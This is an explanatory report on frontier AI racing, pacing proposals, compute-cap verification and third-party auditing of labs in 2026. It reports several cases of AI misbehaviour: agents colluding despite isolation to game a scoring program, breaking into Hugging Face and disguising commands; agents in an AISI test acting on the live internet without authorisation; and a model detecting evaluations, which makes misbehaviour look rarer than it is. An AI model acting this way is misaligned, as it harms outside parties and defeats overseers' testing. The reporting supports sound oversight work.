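*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, but a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The labs would slow to the same pace without the rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team learns that its rival is close but can't use the rival's work.

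Gan took the 18-month and 75% inputs from a scenario, so the results aren't a forecast. Gan also points out that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

Labs can't always share evidence about safety without revealing progress. A lab that publicly warns of its model's dangerous new ability also tells competitors that it has such a model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how a rival sometimes responds to a verified warning by speeding up, which leads the most advanced labs to stay silent more often. In the paper, paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel can make that reaction to each warning much less likely. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when it revealed that its unreleased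 Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Defenders needed this information, but disclosing it also showed rivals what was possible.

There is little experimental evidence on any of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race. It links unsafe choices to falling behind and to the opponent's behaviour, but these findings were exploratory. The main question it registered in advance was about the level of risk.

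### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have adopted safety policies that depend on what their rivals do. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI kept this promise, because OpenAI would decide which projects were careful and how close they were.

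Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

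Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did, but a footnote in the 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

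The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
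| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. The second promise is especially fragile because it requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single secretive rival can release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing such evidence, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

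None of the commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

Gan's model partly supports the company's reasoning. In the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a common rule. But a company that wants to relax its own rules has a reason to think badly of its competitors, so it should publish its evidence about them when it invokes such a clause.

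### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Companies also react to claims about how little a rival spends. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

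The $5.6 million figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on chips and data centres, although the figure excluded the cost of the training that turned V3 into R1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. Sam Altman called R1 impressive for the price and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

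Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. He said Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said the news was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier. He thought this made controls on chip exports even more important, a view that also served Anthropic's interests.

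Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's figure was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's training computation, spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, works out to about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, or a third of an H800's maximum at the standard precision. That is an ordinary rate for a large training run, so DeepSeek's claim was credible. Most of the alarm came from people comparing the cost of one run with other companies' entire budgets.

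### What the 2026 pacing proposals ask for

In 2026 several AI companies said they might need to slow down together. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, which Axios describes as a first for a leading lab. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's conditions were that well-resourced labs in several countries would agree to stop under the same circumstances and that each could verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to define what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

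In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development. Fortune (2026) reports that such tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI responded that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

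In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the companies should slow down now. Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the biggest companies.

Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House, but it was much weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. It also does little for trust between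 rivals if each auditor's report goes only to the audited company's board.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In a post preserved by The Code/X Archive, Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred approach would slow only the very best models and let companies that are catching up continue.

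Slowing the leaders partly answers the complaint about protecting big companies, but it requires everyone to agree on who is ahead. It would also narrow the lead, which makes the leader less careful in the 2013 model. Lawmakers would therefore have to combine the slowdown with safety rules that the leader couldn't relax.

### Checking a limit on training

Inspectors can't easily measure the speed of research, but they can count chips. A simple limit would therefore cap the computing power that a company may use to train one model. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and each chip manages 400 trillion a second. Breaking the cap would take

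10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about a month on 100,000 chips. A company with 2,000 chips would need four years, so inspectors could mostly ignore it.

Inspectors can first compare chipmakers' sales records, electricity bills and logs of which jobs were assigned to which machines. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for only 90,000, it could use the other 10,000 to break the cap in less than ten months.

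The chips themselves could supply more evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the company to show which training run produced each fingerprint. If a secret run used 5% of the chips throughout the period, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

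1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

whether the company owned 10,000 chips or a million. Of course, this works only if every chip is on the inspectors' list and its log is honest. Remote attestation is weaker here than it is for protecting customers' data, because the suspect owns the chip and has plenty of time to tamper with it. Inspectors would need to visit data centres, match serial numbers to sales records, and look for broken seals. They should work for a neutral body, so that no company has to show its code to a competitor.

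Even if companies report their computing power honestly, inspectors still have to distinguish training from serving customers. In traditional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, which shows up in network traffic. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which looks a lot like answering customers. Better training methods also let companies build stronger models with the same computing power, so a fixed cap on computing power would become less effective over time.

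### Lessons from arms control

According to Fortune, some experts want an AI agreement modelled on nuclear arms control. The history of arms control supports verification, but it also shows how rivals get around limits.

Ignorance about a rival's progress didn't make the Cold War safer. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own missile programme. In 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. Armstrong and colleagues' safest case requires teams to have no information and make no assumptions, but worried governments and companies tend to assume the worst.

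The first strategic weapons agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. AI companies under a cap on computing power would likewise have a strong incentive to get more out of each chip.

Inspectors can sometimes check a number without learning a secret. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Fingerprints of a model's weights could similarly allow rival developers to check claims without seeing the weights themselves.

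The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

AI is harder to control than missiles in one important respect. A company can train a forbidden model on the same chips it uses to answer customers' questions, whereas missiles have no ordinary business use.

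### Antitrust limits

In the United States, an agreement to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Lawfare warns that courts might see a pause as direct competitors agreeing on when to bring products to market.

Good intentions may not be a legal defence for rivals who agree to limit competition. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that companies can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress could make an exception.

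This strictness is justified because companies that meet to discuss slowing development for safety could just as easily agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Sharing evidence about safety is less risky than agreeing on release dates, but details about a model's abilities can still reveal a company's commercial plans. Askell and colleagues recommended joint safety research that followed federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the government withdrew those guidelines in December 2024.

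A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. They could report their computing records to a government agency, which would tell competitors only whether each company had kept to the limit. Rivals would then get the evidence they need about each other's conduct without learning exactly how far ahead anyone was.

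## What can outside testers and auditors establish?

Outside testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and auditors who read a company's records can show that the company claims more than its evidence supports. Neither can yet show that a company is hiding nothing. In 2026 leading developers let outsiders see much more than before, but the companies still chose what to show and could remove evidence from the published reports.

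### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing a company

A tester gives a model tasks and reports how it did, which requires access to the model but not to the company's files. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the same model might have succeeded with more attempts or better tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) accepts that a claim about a model's limits is only as strong as the effort made to draw out its abilities.

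Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had substantially sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced ("frontier") models, was allowed to read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

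METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Testing a released model would not have revealed this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's files.

A verifier can also find that a claim lacks support without finding it false. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

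*Frontier AI Auditing* explains how a sound test of one model can give a false picture of its developer. The public chatbot may be well guarded while a stronger internal model runs with few restrictions. The company may loosen a filter the week after the test. Or it may secure its website but leave its model weights poorly protected, so a thief could run the model without filters. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole company, including its chips and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

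### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, and dozens of co-authors proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A level describes how sure an auditor can be of a finding, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can catch | Rough cost |
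|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, training logs, chip records and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't lying | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
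| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |

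A company that lies can pass an audit at either of the first two levels. An AAL-2 auditor will probably miss a secret model trained on chips the company never mentions. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which nobody will assume good faith, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

When Brundage and his co-authors published the scale in January 2026, only AAL-1 was practical. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits to reach that level. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers and funders soon invested heavily in the methods. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 for the leaders. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research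 and Transluce. The cost figures are loose guesses.

A real assessment can meet some requirements of one level while missing a basic part of the level below. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 included months of interviews and internal records, as AAL-2 requires. But according to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor got access to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, which is a basic part of AAL-1.

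### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its staff and internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access much like an employee's.

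OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from past training and test runs. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce, and each team member needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refuses.

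The agreement also forbids Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public won't see findings about models it has no other way to learn about.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, four-month stay by six people. Apollo will assess claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion" (subversion means a model working covertly against its developer). Assessing such a claim is more useful than reporting generally on how safe OpenAI seems, because evidence could show the claim to be false. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block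 testimony that nobody can back up with documents.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes researchers who said OpenAI had not delivered what Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other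 employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Von Arx is right that the access falls short of what Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But OpenAI did this voluntarily, and the assessors will see material that outside testers have rarely seen.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took free tokens but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

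Readers can't retrace most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable worry if a rival's progress can start a race. METR used a right it had negotiated to say that the redactions mattered. Brinsa quotes its admission that readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The assessment therefore supports METR's own claim much better than it helps others check what Anthropic claims.

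### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

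They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. If OpenAI had published this detailed account of an embarrassing failure itself, outsiders probably wouldn't have believed it.

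OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The report therefore shows how the attack unfolded but not why the models behaved that way. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need, among other things, the ability to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

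In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it ran, though METR saw this only on a small scale. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

METR took no payment, but estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, the second time because they had complained in their draft about missing data. Outsiders who have the right to describe gaps in the evidence can persuade a company to fill them.

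### Government testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems since the British government set it up in 2023. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it relies on developers to give it early access voluntarily. The government is also trying to attract investment from those developers.

AISI's cyber tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it. A model can score well on them and still have a good record of refusing to hack. OpenAI (2026) points out that such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose, so the results don't describe the public product.

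Testing can cause harm. In one AISI evaluation, agents attempted a security challenge 122 times. AISI says that in ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Connecting agents to the internet can make test results more realistic, but the risk of such incidents is a good reason to keep them offline.

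| Assessment | Access | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts, messages and staff, for dates OpenAI chose | No fee; about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI | METR wrote the report; OpenAI could redact it |
| METR at Anthropic | Interviews, unreleased test scores and internal records | No fee; free tokens from Anthropic | METR wrote the report; Anthropic could redact it |
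| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
| AISI's model tests | Models that companies provide voluntarily | British taxpayers | AISI, under agreements that the public mostly can't read |

These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, as the report disclosed at the top (METR, 2026).

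### What happened to the claims about Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, some decades old. The company said it would not release the model to the public, but would give selected companies and maintainers of important software access so that they could fix the flaws first.

Outsiders could check very little of this on the day, because nearly all the flaws were still unrepaired and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published hashes of its unreleased reports so it could later prove it had already written them. It also said that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the severity rating in 89% of them. That was useful evidence about the quality of the reports, though Anthropic had hired the contractors.

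Critics suspected that the announcement was marketing, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of attention. Gary Marcus called it overblown. Others noted that Anthropic had run a prominent browser test with some of the browser's protections switched off. AISLE, a security company, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and many of the models recognised them. This weakened the claim that only Mythos could detect such flaws, but the experiment left out much of the work, which is searching a whole operating system for the relevant code.

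AISI published its own results within a week. The hardest of its tests that any model had completed by then was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done once. This small sample is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, but it rules out zero. AISI also reported limitations, including the network's lack of active defenders. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level.

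Software maintainers supplied a different kind of evidence. Mozilla said that it had fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single release of its Firefox browser. The results were less impressive for curl, a widely used data-transfer program led by Daniel Stenberg. A Mythos scan listed five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, but Stenberg's team accepted only one, of low severity. Curl's developers had already searched their code heavily with other tools, so there may have been fewer flaws left to find.

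The claim that Mythos could find serious flaws that people had missed held up. So did the claim that it was better at long attacks than earlier models, at least on undefended networks. The claim that it had found "thousands" of flaws became more believable as maintainers published fixes, but no outsider had counted the flaws when Anthropic used the number. Tests can inform the judgement of whether the model was too dangerous to release, but they can't settle it. The UK government has since tried frontier models in its own cyber defence because simulated tests provide only limited evidence about real use.

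The critics were right to ask for evidence in April, but anyone who still dismissed the model's abilities as hype after AISI and Mozilla had reported their findings was ignoring the evidence.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

Cryptography offers one way to test models even though developers don't want to hand over their weights and testers don't want to hand over their questions. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could publish a hash of its model's weights, run the model on a tester's questions, and produce a proof that a model with that hash gave those answers, which anyone could check without seeing the weights.

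The proofs are extremely slow to produce. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 2,000 tokens in just under 15 minutes on one chip. The run itself takes about

2 × (13 × 10⁹) × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations

which the same chip can do in less than a second. Proving 1,000 answers of that length would take about ten days. Attempts at AISI's simulated attack used up to 100 million tokens each, and at the same rate a proof covering that many would take about 17 months. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore practical for short tests of small models, but not for the agents that people worry about most.

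Attested hardware requires much less computation. The developer sends encrypted weights to a sealed machine, the tester sends encrypted questions, and only the score comes out. Remote attestation lets both sides check which program ran. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge demonstrated such an audit with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical requests on Nvidia's H100 chips, and almost none for a model with 70 billion parameters. Model size is therefore not a serious obstacle. But both sides have to trust the chip, and someone with physical access may be able to forge its reports.

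With either method, the developer could still submit a different model from the one it sells. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that its public service runs weights with the same hash as the submitted model. An auditor also can't learn from either method whether managers ignored a bad result.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules apply specifically to frontier developers. They mostly require companies to write down what they do about catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Only the European code calls for outside testing.

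| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main target | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as California, after amendments |
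| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside testing | Expected, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used it | Not required |
| False statements | Fines for misleading the regulator | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | A similar ban |
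| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show some other way of meeting the AI Act's requirements. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. They send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

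California's ban is closer to what an outsider wants because it covers a company's public statements. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models, how it manages those risks, or whether it follows its own safety framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The law therefore covers "we tested this model for biological risks before release", but not "this is the best coding model in the world", which is left to ordinary consumer and securities law.

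SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. That makes the framework's promises more credible, but gives the company a reason to promise less. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that neither state law covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

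In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the results of their safety tests, to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

### Who chooses the auditor?

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and his co-authors want a similar body for AI. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

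METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. But access matters more to it than money, and a company that dislikes one report needn't invite METR back. METR is unusually frank about this pressure. It says in its Hugging Face report that it didn't want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A law giving investigators a right to enter after a serious incident, as they have after an airliner crash, would remove much of the pressure.

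A company can also shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of getting a clean report from any one auditor. If it can quietly hire five and publish only the best report, its chance rises to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Publishing only favorable audits misleads readers in the same way as testing many model variants and publishing only the luckiest result. Standard contracts would help, as would requiring companies to announce every audit before it starts, so that outsiders notice when a report never appears.

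### Findings that expire

An audit covers a company at one moment, and AI companies change their products constantly. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra over three days, so its findings were about a slightly different model from the one that launched. OpenAI's principles for assessors, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible for a security hole, but the report should still include what the assessors originally found, or readers will learn only about the repaired version.

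*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, far more than the six weeks of assessment at OpenAI, with detailed reports at least every three months.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. During Apollo's tests, a model called Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but it mentioned being tested so much more often that Apollo became less confident in the improvement.

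Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. Then

observed rate = 2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%

and 1,000 test sessions will turn up about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20. If the tester sees none at all, the rule of three suggests a rate below 0.3% in tests, but the rate in real use could be as high as 3%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this, because the error is in the kind of test.

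Testers can at least measure how well a model tells a test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also measured this ability, which lets a tester judge how much reassurance to take from the sabotage results.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals. With that access, they could look for signs that the model has recognised a test even when it doesn't write this down, and see whether suppressing those signs changes its behaviour. Evaluators can also examine what models did in ordinary work, where there are fewer clues that suggest a test. One claim that Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will assess, for example, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
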